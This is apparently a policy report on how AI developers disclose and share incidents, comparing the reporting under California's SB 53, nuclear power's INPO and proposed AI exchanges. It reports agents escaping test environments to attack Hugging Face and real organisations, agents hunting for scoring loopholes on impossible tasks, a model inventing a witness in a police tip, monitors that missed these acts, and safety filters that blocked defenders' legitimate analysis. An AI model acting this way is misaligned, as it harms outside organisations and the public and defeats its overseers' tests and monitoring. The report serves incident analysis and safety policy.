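Hugging Face published a lesson that OpenAI could not have put in its own report. When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial AI models, they were blocked by the models' safety filters, which couldn't tell a defender from an attacker. The staff switched to a freely available model on their own computers, and Hugging Face advised other organisations to have one ready. OpenAI then admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme for defenders.

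Corporate security chiefs also worked from the public facts. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), which hundreds of them reviewed, came out six days after OpenAI's statement. Meanwhile, AI executives were pressing OpenAI for details, and on July 24 the company promised a technical report, according to Fortune (2026). Arnold and Llerena noted that many of the best questions came from employees of OpenAI and its competitors, academics, and online sceptics. A confidential report would not have reached most of these people.

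METR's investigation then found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of those agents joined the attack. Outsiders had previously believed that one or two agents were responsible, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

METR also corrected OpenAI's account of the motive. OpenAI had said in July that the agents were after the test's solutions, but METR concluded that they seemed mainly to want to know how the scoring worked. Many had received tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and were looking for a way to pass anyway. OpenAI's own figures support this. Its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other.

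The two explanations call for different precautions. A developer that believed OpenAI's first account might guard its answer keys more carefully, while one that had read METR's would also remove impossible tasks and check whether its agents could contact each other.

OpenAI also disclosed in its August account that it had software that monitors models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but had not used it on these tests. When OpenAI ran the current version on the old records, it found that the software would have alerted security staff more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI now requires this monitoring whenever its more capable models use tools in training or testing. After the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

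METR's investigation had limits. The team spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, covered a period that OpenAI chose, and answered seven agreed questions. OpenAI could remove anything not already public. METR said OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions except where the report noted it. But METR also admitted that, while drafting, it had considered the risk of discouraging other developers from inviting investigators, whereas the NTSB doesn't need an airline's invitation to investigate a crash.

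#### What publication cost OpenAI

In late August, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI, and attorneys general in other states made their own requests, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). California sued in November. The state alleged that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported.

OpenAI's account of the warnings it missed is directly relevant to whether the attack was foreseeable, even if California doesn't rely on it. Another company's lawyers might now advise it to publish less. But the case is weak evidence of how candid developers would be if they could choose silence. OpenAI could hardly have kept its role secret for long, because Hugging Face had already gone public and told law enforcement.

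### Anthropic's search of its own records

OpenAI's disclosure led a competitor, Anthropic, to discover incidents it had not known about. Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that it began searching its test records in response to the disclosure, and it repeated this statement a month later in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

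Anthropic began the search on July 23, two days after OpenAI's statement, and stopped all its hacking tests the same day. It reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. By July 24 it had found six runs, making up three incidents, in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems. It contacted the three organisations on July 27 and published its findings on July 30.

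The earliest of these incidents dated from April. Neither Anthropic nor the first two organisations it reached had noticed anything. No reporting law would have uncovered these incidents, because a developer can't report an incident it hasn't noticed.

This affects the break-even condition, in which publication can lower the share of incidents that developers report. Anthropic's search suggests that publication can also raise that share by prompting other developers to look for incidents, though nobody has measured by how much. In the earlier voluntary example, a confidential system had to pass on more than 45% of its lessons to do better than publication. If such searches raised reporting under publication from 40 in 100 incidents to 50, that threshold would rise to about 56%.

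#### How much detail Anthropic needed

Anthropic began its search with little technical information. OpenAI's first statement did not name the software whose flaw the agents had exploited, and the software's maker was still working on a fix. OpenAI named the software on July 28, five days after Anthropic began looking. Hugging Face's notice on July 16 had described the attack in some detail but had not identified the attacker as a model under test. Other developers needed that fact to know that they should check their own tests.

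Anthropic found a different fault from OpenAI's. OpenAI's agents had exploited an unknown flaw to reach the internet, whereas Claude had a working connection because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing company. A warning that models had left their test environments was enough to uncover both problems. Even the short statements that SB 53 requires could therefore help other developers if the state published them promptly.

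Anthropic later used details of the Hugging Face attack in its own research and thanked OpenAI for publishing them. It deliberately trained a model in 80 flawed training environments where cheating could earn a reward, then tested it in simulations based partly on the attack. The model tended to break out of its simulated test environment and attack other systems. Anthropic's released models did not misbehave to the same degree.

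This is direct evidence that developers can learn from incidents others publish, but it is one case, and it comes from Anthropic's own account. The July report also compares Anthropic's conduct favourably with OpenAI's, so Anthropic had a commercial reason to publish it. The attack was front-page news, and a minor near miss might not have led anyone to search 141,006 records. A confidential warning to every developer on July 21 might have prompted the same search, but no American agency had a duty to send one.

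#### Accounts that changed

Anthropic's first report was incomplete. A wider search covered 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reported in September that the search found a fourth break-in, from January, in a batch of records the July review had missed.

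Anthropic also revised its explanation. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure. By the end of August it also blamed two faults in the models: they had explained away evidence that their targets were real, and they had been willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. If Anthropic had filed its July account with California and used its right not to amend it, the state would have missed one incident and part of the explanation.

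### The false tip to Philadelphia police

On October 9, Anthropic disclosed a different group of incidents. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes one from July 18, when Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was about an unsolved homicide and had a police tip form. Anthropic had told the model not to create accounts, make purchases or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to fill in forms.

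The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone near the scene who matched the description, but the page contained no description. Police said their system had marked the message as spam and that nobody had passed it on for investigation.

Other Claude models had exploited flaws in outside servers and worked around restrictions to reach paid data. Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would catch such behaviour.

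Anthropic's July search covered hacking tests, so it would probably have missed the tip, which came from an ordinary web-browsing exercise. In both kinds of test, the model's instructions did not rule out an action that affected real people. A developer that searches only for incidents resembling a rival's may overlook the same weakness in other kinds of test.

Philadelphia police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting Claude's false tip "unacceptable". Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes them as saying that such cases "involve real victims, grieving families". The two months include the time before Anthropic noticed the tip, so they don't show how long it waited after finding out. A spam filter caught the message. If it hadn't, detectives could have spent those weeks looking for a witness who did not exist.

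A report to California would not have helped, because SB 53 doesn't require the state to tell the people or organisations that an incident affects. Publication might not have helped either, since a police department can't be expected to read every AI company's website. The police needed a phone call, and a law could require developers to tell affected parties within a few days of discovering an incident, whether or not anyone else sees the report.

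### Examples that METR saw and the public did not

On October 20, METR published a review of part of Anthropic's latest risk report. METR examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, there was little risk of catastrophe from models acting against their developer's intentions. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards.

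Anthropic showed METR some examples that it withheld from the public version. After seeing them, METR judged Anthropic's monitoring weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would therefore have been too confident in the monitoring, like the hospital advisers who searched the FDA's database without knowing about its hidden reports.

METR's review partly corrected that impression. Readers still can't see the examples, but they now know that the examples exist and count against Anthropic's monitoring. An outside reviewer with access to an incident office's confidential reports could likewise say whether the reports are more or less worrying than the public summary.

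### Weaknesses in cryptography

On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when.

The public learned that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, that they pose no immediate threat, and that they do not affect the government's post-quantum standards, which are newer forms of encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies will move their own systems to these standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. The companies did not name the affected algorithms. They will not publish their methods, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always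 existed'* (Constantin, 2026).

#### Why withholding the methods is justified

An attacker who knew the methods might be able to use them against anyone who relies on the affected encryption, which organisations can't replace quickly. Even Anthropic and OpenAI, with their money and engineers, expect to need until 2027 to replace it. By contrast, before Hugging Face published its notice, it closed the flaws that had let agents into its systems.

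Defenders also have little need for the methods, because they can already move to the post-quantum standards without knowing how the old encryption fails. But an AI developer that reads about another company's runaway agents needs to know much more about the cause before it can fix its own tests.

The secrecy doesn't protect the companies from blame, either. The weaknesses are in mathematics that other people developed, and finding them makes the companies' models look impressive.

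This makes the announcement the closest of the three to an order in a dark pool. Like the pension fund, the companies had done nothing wrong, and revealing the methods is dangerous only until organisations have replaced the affected encryption. The comparison also implies that the companies should publish the methods after that, but they have not said that they will.

#### What the secrecy cost

The public received mixed messages. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) describes two government notices from December 2. In one, the National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. In the other, the NSA and two other agencies said there was no immediate and widespread threat. Reuters couldn't immediately reconcile the two. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi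 and Kay, 2026) reported that a week of conflicting warnings had rattled markets.

Better coordination could have prevented much of this confusion without revealing the methods, but some of it was harder to avoid. Bitcoin owners, for example, can't tell whether the weaknesses affect the signatures that protect their money, because the companies haven't named the algorithms. Organisations that can't replace everything at once don't know which systems to replace first, and independent cryptographers can't check the claim that there is no immediate threat.

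The companies also withheld the exact dates of their discoveries, which is harder to justify. A date would do little to help an attacker, but without one, outsiders cannot tell how long the companies and the government waited before warning the public.

#### Hazardous detail and the fact of an incident

Anthropic and OpenAI told the public that a problem existed, roughly what kind it was, and what to do about it. SB 53's exemption covers even the fact that an incident took place, and the danger of publishing an attack method can't justify an exemption that broad.

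In July, OpenAI disclosed the attack at once but withheld the name of the faulty software until a week later. A regulator could sort the details of each report in the same way, by asking whether a detail would help someone cause harm and whether other developers or affected people need it to protect themselves. Naming the software while its maker was still repairing it would have helped someone cause harm. Disclosing that models had left a test environment would not, and other developers needed to know it. That disclosure prompted Anthropic to begin its search.

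Some details will pass only one of the two tests, such as an attack method that other developers need to check their own defences. The regulator could send those details only to organisations that can use them, and publish the rest.

### Comparing the three disclosures

| | Hugging Face attack | False tip to police | Cryptographic weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| First to know outside the developer | Hugging Face, which detected the attack itself | Philadelphia police, after about two months | US government, "promptly" |
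| Delay before the public knew | 5 days from the start of the attack, or 10 for OpenAI's role | 83 days | Unknown, because the companies withheld the dates |
| What the developer did | Strengthened its test environments and extended its monitoring | Switched off live internet access for internal evaluations | Moved its switch to new encryption forward to the first half of 2027 |
| What others did | Anthropic searched its records; states investigated; California sued | Police criticised the delay | US agencies urged a faster switch to new encryption |

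Other developers learned the most from the most public disclosure, which also led to the most legal trouble. That disclosure also concerned the most serious incident, so the comparison can't show how much of either effect came from publicity.

The Hugging Face attack also revealed a gap in SB 53, which confidential reports could not have done. Officials who relied on mandatory reports would not have noticed the gap. Because the attack was public, critics could test the law's definition against it within days, well before Governor Newsom ordered his review.

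## Exchanges open only to members, in nuclear power and in AI

Since soon after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the companies that run America's nuclear power plants have told each other about their failures through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). They founded and pay for this non-profit, and they agree not to show its reports to outsiders. INPO's members can read about failures at each other's plants. Some dark pools also choose who can take part, but their customers can't see each other's orders. Six AI companies also have a members-only exchange, and another group of technology companies proposed a second in August 2026.

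### How nuclear plants warn each other

At Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, a valve stuck open and the operators, misled by their instruments, cut back the emergency cooling water. Part of the reactor's core melted. Eighteen months earlier, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had made the same mistake. The Davis-Besse reactor was running at low power and was not damaged. Nobody gave Three Mile Island's operators a clear warning about the incident.

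INPO began work later in 1979 to close that gap. It now has about 375 staff, some of them on loan from its members for 18 to 24 months. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, put INPO's annual budget at about $110 million in its *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026. That is a little over $1 million for each American reactor.

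INPO's staff review events at members' plants and send every member a report on those that could happen elsewhere. GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991) describes a case in which INPO acted faster than the NRC. In June 1989, poor drainage caused an electrical fault at the Brunswick plant in North Carolina. Maintenance staff trying to clear the fault put a jumper cable in the wrong place. Two pumps that circulate water through the reactor lost power, and the plant had to shut the reactor down. INPO sent its members a report on September 27. The NRC's staff decided only in December that the industry needed a warning, and they dropped their draft when they learned of INPO's report.

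Members may use INPO's reports to improve their plants but not to gain a competitive advantage, and they are expected to keep INPO's documents out of lawsuits. INPO also inspects plants, but it keeps each plant's detailed results private from other members. A manager at another plant can learn what went wrong at Brunswick, but not what INPO's inspectors thought of Brunswick's management.

### Why members act on the warnings

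INPO has no legal power over its members, so it relies on pressure from other companies in the industry. Its inspection teams include staff from other plants. Each plant receives a list of weaknesses and an overall score, and INPO checks whether the company has fixed the problems. If a company doesn't respond, INPO's chief executive speaks to the company's chief executive and then, if necessary, to its board. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the company's membership.

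Suspension from INPO could be expensive. Members have told INPO to give its inspection reports to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer the industry set up for itself, which looks for problems that might make a plant uninsurable. Jack Devanney, who writes a blog about nuclear power, argues that an owner would find it nearly impossible to insure a plant outside INPO. American law also makes reactor owners share the cost of a major accident at any owner's plant once that plant's own insurance runs out, so each company has a financial reason to care how the others operate.

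Nuclear companies also share a reputation. Claims Journal (2010) reported that nuclear executives recommended INPO's model to other industries after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. Michael Morris, who ran the utility American Electric Power, said that nuclear companies knew "we sink or swim together" and added, "When the CEO of INPO calls you, you call him back immediately."

Most of this evidence comes from people inside the industry, and INPO contributed the chapter about itself in the NRC's report. The NRC also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, so it is hard to say how much of the later safety improvement was due to INPO. The account of why members cooperate is still believable because it is based on their financial interests.

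AI developers have weaker reasons to cooperate than the electricity companies that founded INPO. Those companies mostly served separate areas at the time, though some now compete, while AI developers sell similar products to the same customers. AI developers also don't have to pay for each other's accidents. Mutual insurance could change that. If five developers insured each other equally and one caused $500 million of damage, each would pay $100 million. Each would then have a strong reason to ask the others, before anything went wrong, how they tested their agents.

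### What the NRC publishes separately

Plant operators must report certain events to the NRC, including shutdowns and departures from a plant's technical specifications, and the NRC publishes these reports. It also publishes its inspection reports and two kinds of warning to the industry: bulletins, which generally require a written reply from each plant, and information notices, which don't.

Anyone could therefore find out that Brunswick had shut down its reactor, but only the industry and the NRC received INPO's analysis of the causes and its judgement that other plants might have the same weakness. This arrangement, in which the basic facts of an event are public and much of the candid analysis is private, is similar to the two-part report suggested earlier for California's AI developers.

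The weakness of this arrangement is that a regulator may publish less when it knows the industry has already had a private warning. GAO found about 12 such cases in two years. The NRC was issuing about 90 information notices a year at the time, so the public missed roughly one in sixteen. In one case, NRC staff were drafting a notice about badly adjusted relief valves at three plants when INPO sent out its own report, and they dropped the notice to avoid duplication. A reader of the public files could still have found reports from individual plants, but not the NRC's view that the problem might be general. GAO recommended that the NRC issue its notices whether or not INPO had covered the same subject.

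The NRC carried out 10 special inspections of plants' management in 1981, then cut them to between three and six a year because INPO was doing similar work. By 1991, GAO had found no evidence that the NRC was relying on INPO's inspections in place of its own. The NRC had told its inspectors to read INPO's inspection reports but not to keep copies or base regulatory action on them.

INPO's officials told GAO that publication would make plants less candid. They also argued that a company facing public criticism would stop trying to exceed its legal requirements and focus on meeting them. This is a good argument for keeping inspection results private. INPO's standards are higher than the law's, so a safe and law-abiding plant can still receive a long list of criticisms. Publishing the list would give companies a reason to lobby for lower standards. The argument is weaker for reports of events,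 since the public already knows that the event happened.

If INPO discovers something that a member company should have reported to the NRC, it tells the company's managers. If they still don't report a failure to comply with federal rules, INPO makes sure that the NRC finds out. An AI exchange could adopt the same policy. Without it, a developer might treat a confidential report to its competitors as a substitute for the report it owes the government.

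### The lawsuit over INPO's reports

INPO began giving the NRC its event reports in 1982, on condition that the NRC would not release them without INPO's consent. In 1984, a campaign group called the Critical Mass Energy Project asked the NRC for copies under the Freedom of Information Act. The NRC refused under the Act's Exemption 4, which covers confidential commercial or financial information that the government obtains from others.

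The case lasted eight years because the Act doesn't define "confidential". Under a test dating from 1974, the NRC had to show that releasing the reports was likely to do one of two things:

- make it harder for the government to get such information in future;
- cause substantial harm to the competitive position of whoever supplied it.

The NRC admitted that it could order plants to hand the reports over, which made it hard to prove that disclosure would affect the information it received in future. But it argued that reports obtained by force would be less candid. In 1991, three appeal judges asked for evidence of this, including testimony from ordinary plant employees about whether they would speak less freely to INPO. The full court withdrew that ruling and reheard the case, so the judges decided it without the testimony. The testimony would have been useful evidence on whether publicity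 discourages reporting, which also matters for AI.

In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1992), the D.C. Circuit ruled for the NRC by seven votes to four. The majority kept the 1974 test for information that companies must supply, but created an easier test for information they volunteer. An agency can withhold volunteered commercial information if the supplier would not customarily release such information to the public. The agency has to prove the custom, but not that publication would do any harm. The majority called it "a matter of common sense" that people whose confidences the government betrayed would stop cooperating. In March 1993, the Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal.

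The campaigners warned that agencies and companies could now agree to keep information from the public by having companies volunteer reports that the agency had the power to demand. They alleged that the NRC had done this by dropping plans for much wider compulsory reporting when INPO offered to run a voluntary system. The majority replied that the Act does not oblige agencies to use their powers in the way that makes the most information public.

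Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who joined the Supreme Court the following year, objected in her dissent that companies could make information confidential simply by withholding it long enough to establish a custom, and that no judge would then ask whether the custom was reasonable. INPO's reports would also have helped people judge how well the NRC responded to safety warnings, which is the kind of scrutiny the Act exists to allow. As an example of what the public stood to lose, Ginsburg cited a 1990 case about silicone breast implants. A court applying the older test had refused to let the FDA withhold unfavorable animal test results and consumer complaints, which few companies would customarily publish.

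#### What changed in 2019

The Supreme Court abandoned the 1974 test in a case about food stamps. The *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the government how much money individual grocery shops received through the programme. According to the Justice Department's *Food Mktg. Inst. v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), a summary of the ruling, six justices held that commercial information is confidential at least when two conditions are met:

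- the owner customarily and actually keeps it private;
- the government has promised to keep it private.

They left open whether the government's promise is always necessary.

Before this ruling, a company legally required to hand over information had stronger grounds for secrecy if publication would damage its competitive position or the quality of the information. Now it can claim the exemption without showing substantial competitive harm. A 2016 amendment to the Act limits the ruling's effect by generally requiring agencies to foresee some harm before withholding a record.

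Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by Justices Ginsburg and Sotomayor, would have required genuine harm to the owner's business, not just embarrassment. People use the Act to find out how officials deal with companies, and Breyer wrote that it "should not be unavailable whenever government and business wish it so".

That is a realistic concern for AI. If a federal law required developers to report incidents, and the agency receiving the reports promised to keep them private, the agency might be able to refuse requests for them even if the law had no confidentiality clause like California's, because developers already keep most such information private. If Congress wanted part of each report to be public, it would be safer to say so in the law.

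### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry-funded non-profit for developers of the most capable AI models. Its executive director, Chris Meserole (2026), told Congress in June that it had six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they signed an agreement to share three kinds of information, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*:

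- vulnerabilities, such as "jailbreaks", which are ways of getting past a model's safeguards;
- threats, such as signs that someone is trying to break into a developer's systems or manipulate its models;
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as an ability to help make biological weapons or to act without human control.

About a year later, the forum announced that members had shared information of all three kinds, including collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. It had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data on dangerous biological and hacking questions. It did not publish the number of reports, how long they took to reach other members, or any example of a fault a member had fixed as a result. The forum could release all of these without naming anyone, much as NASA publishes monthly totals of pilots' reports and the alerts it sends.

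The agreement doesn't set up an incident reporting system like INPO's. Sharing is voluntary, and a developer could learn about a jailbreak through the forum without hearing that an agent had damaged a customer's system. In a May brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) itself treated information sharing and incident reporting as separate activities and asked for clearer legal protection for companies that share.

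OpenAI and Anthropic are both members of the forum, but Anthropic said it began searching its records because of OpenAI's public statement about the attack on Hugging Face. This doesn't show that the forum failed, because OpenAI confirmed its agents' role only a day before announcing it. A private channel can't warn other developers much sooner when a public warning is about to come out. It would be more useful for the minor incidents and near misses that developers don't announce.

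Members have also used the forum to protect their businesses. *Frontier Model Forum*, an online article that cites Bloomberg, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began using the forum in April 2026 to share ways of detecting Chinese competitors that copy their models by training on the models' answers. This could also improve safety, because copied models may lack the originals' safeguards. But INPO forbids using shared information to gain an advantage over competitors.

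### SAFE, the exchange proposed in 2026

Two weeks after OpenAI's statement about Hugging Face, the Open Secure AI Alliance published a draft plan for the Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat helped write it, according to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026). None of those five companies belongs to the Frontier Model Forum. Their main businesses are in chips, security and software that other companies use to run AI, and Hugging Face had just been attacked.

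Members would have to report an incident if an AI system:

- got into another organisation's systems, or exploited them, without permission;
- breached confidential information;
- kept probing a live target after its operator began to suspect that it had no permission.

Members would also have to report some near misses. These rules come from the draft as described in Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), which quotes one of the draft's principles: "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable." A member couldn't avoid reporting by explaining that its model had treated the target as simulated.

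SAFE's rules would have covered the attack on Hugging Face, and the break-ins that Anthropic later found in its own records, without anyone having to argue over whether they involved deception or catastrophic risk. The rules would probably miss some other incidents in this report. Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police went through a form that anyone could fill in. An agent that deletes its own customer's files, or deceives its developer, may not have entered anyone else's system or exposed secrets. SAFE is mainly a plan for security incidents, so it would need wider rules to cover other AI failures.

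The draft also sets deadlines. The table applies them to the attack on Hugging Face, assuming they run from July 20, when OpenAI and Hugging Face compared evidence.

| SAFE's deadline | What a member must do | Date for this attack | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Tell the affected organisation | July 20 | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face |
| 72 hours | Tell customers whose data may have been exposed | July 23 | Hugging Face had warned its users on July 16 |
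| Four business days | Send SAFE a confidential report | July 24 | SAFE did not exist |
| 30 days | Publish a preliminary account, where appropriate | August 19 | OpenAI published a statement on July 21 |
| 90 days | Report on repairs | October 18 | OpenAI published a fuller account on August 26 |

OpenAI published faster than the draft would have required, but the victim had already made the attack public. The deadlines would matter more for incidents that only the developer knows about. Even then, the 30-day public account is the weakest requirement. Cybersecurity Dive reports that it would be subject to security limits, so a member could cite security and publish late or not at all.

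#### Evidence without legal protection

Members would have to preserve detailed evidence, including the instructions an agent received, the tools it used and the permissions it held. Justin Boitano of Nvidia compared the software that surrounds an agent and records its actions to an aircraft's flight recorder. The preserved evidence could solve one of the problems with California's short statements, because SAFE's analysts could check a developer's explanation against it.

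The same records could help someone sue the developer. Boitano said the plan was modelled on NASA's reporting system for pilots, but that system protects pilots from fines and suspensions, and SAFE has no equivalent. A newsletter from the AI company TinyFish quotes the draft as saying that "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights", and points out that a plaintiff's lawyer could demand the preserved evidence. Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that companies wanted to share. Security teams traditionally exchange warnings about attackers, but those warnings usually concern someone else's wrongdoing. A SAFE report would often describe the member's own mistake, so companies' lawyers may be less willing to share than their security teams.

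SAFE can't protect its members from lawsuits by itself, since only lawmakers can limit how courts and regulators use a report. It could still learn from nuclear power, where operators must report the basic facts to the NRC. Those facts are public, so a company reveals less by discussing them with INPO.

As of August 2026, SAFE was a draft open for public comment. It had no launch date, and nobody could file a report yet.

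### Who would run SAFE, and for whom

Accascina, the pilot and former United Nations official, supports the idea of SAFE but objects that no public body would help run it. NASA's system works partly because NASA is a public institution with no commercial interest in the reports. SAFE would admit government agencies only as "non-controlling observers", and Accascina found no international public institution in the draft.

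Accascina compares SAFE with ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet addresses. ICANN grew out of a 1998 American policy paper, and other countries disputed its legitimacy until the United States gave up its special role in 2016. The internet kept working throughout those years, so the comparison isn't entirely discouraging for SAFE's founders. Accascina's stronger point is that the companies running the pilot will decide what counts as an incident and how to classify it, and that those decisions will be hard to change once there are thousands of reports. Accascina therefore wants organisations from more countries to take part from the beginning. The OECD and United Nations bodies could help design the categories and distribute the lessons, without a veto or access to confidential reports.

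Accascina also doesn't want the company concerned to be the only judge of whether publication is safe, though the company could still correct mistakes and point out specific dangers. The draft calls for independent governance, with no single vendor in control of the findings. That would prevent one company from suppressing a report, but the members could still agree to withhold a report that would embarrass them all. Giving a public body a vote on publication could prevent this.

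Flores, the reader who doubted that AI companies would get the immunity pilots have, asked what SAFE could offer when outsiders can't see incidents for themselves. Accascina replied on CircleID that it would at least provide "a common system of record, rather than no system at all". That modest claim is probably fair. A shared record would help members compare the incidents they chose to report, but it wouldn't reveal those they hid.

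#### Different information for different readers

An exchange doesn't have to choose between showing a report to its members and showing it to everyone. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024), Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues proposed that developers share different information with government, other developers and independent experts. The attack on Hugging Face shows how this could work:

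- The government would learn which organisations the agents had broken into and whether the attack was continuing.
- Other developers would learn how the agents left their test environment and contacted each other, so that they could check their own tests.
- Independent experts would see enough of the agents' records to challenge the developer's explanation, as METR did when it corrected OpenAI's account of the motive.

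This is better than a members-only exchange at catching mistaken explanations, because other developers may not have time to investigate a rival's incident and may not want to criticise the rival. But the three groups don't include the people an incident harms, so developers would still need a separate duty to notify them, like the one in SAFE's draft.

### Who is left out

INPO can reach every company that runs an American nuclear plant because each one needs a licence, and all of them are members. AI has no comparable list of companies, and those an exchange misses matter more when criminals exploit a fault than when it causes accidents at random. Suppose the members of an exchange handle 80% of the work that AI agents do, and all of them fix a fault after a warning. The exchange would prevent about 80% of the random accidents. It may prevent a much smaller share of the attacks, because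 criminals can move to the 20% of work that non-members handle.

Foreign laboratories are the hardest to include. Nuclear companies share some information across borders through the World Association of Nuclear Operators. State Power Investment Corporation, a Chinese state company, can for example ask INPO and the association's Atlanta centre for help, although American export controls have limited what INPO can share abroad. The Frontier Model Forum seems unlikely to admit a Chinese AI laboratory while its members use it to stop Chinese laboratories copying their models.

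Members could miss useful warnings as a result. Flores describes how an agent called ROME, built by the Chinese company Alibaba, escaped its restrictions during training. A firewall flagged the activity, and staff assumed it was an ordinary security problem until they matched the firewall's records with the agent's. Alibaba mentioned this in a long technical paper, and journalists took months to notice. OpenAI later had similar trouble recognising what its own agents were doing. An exchange that does not admit foreign laboratories could still pay someone to read what they publish and pass on the warnings.

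Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, can't see what happens on other people's computers, so they often won't know about an incident unless a user tells them. They also can't force users to install a corrected version. Warnings about these models therefore have to reach deployers, the businesses that run them. SAFE would invite deployers to join, along with cloud providers and operators of critical infrastructure. The forum's six members run AI systems themselves, but a hospital or bank that uses an agent is not a member, even though it may hold the only complete record of an incident.

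Small firms could join SAFE in principle, but they might struggle to investigate an incident and write a confidential report within four business days. INPO bases its dues on how many sites and reactors a company has. An AI exchange could likewise charge small firms less, and it could also lend them investigators. The forum plans to try sharing with non-members, but it would start with other frontier AI companies, so most small firms would still be left out.

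Independent researchers also need a way to report flaws to the exchange. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* explains that developers collect different information under different rules, and that reporting a flaw to one developer doesn't speed up reporting it to another. A researcher who finds a jailbreak that works on five companies' models may have to report it five times, and some researchers post their findings on social media instead. An exchange that accepted reports from outsiders could send each one to every affected developer, including non-members.

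Under SAFE's draft, the exchange could help all of these groups without opening the confidential reports. Where appropriate, it would publish tests, detection rules and recommended settings based on what it had learned. If an agent had escaped through a badly configured internet connection, for example, SAFE could publish a test for that mistake. A three-person company or a laboratory in another country could run the test without knowing whose agent had escaped.
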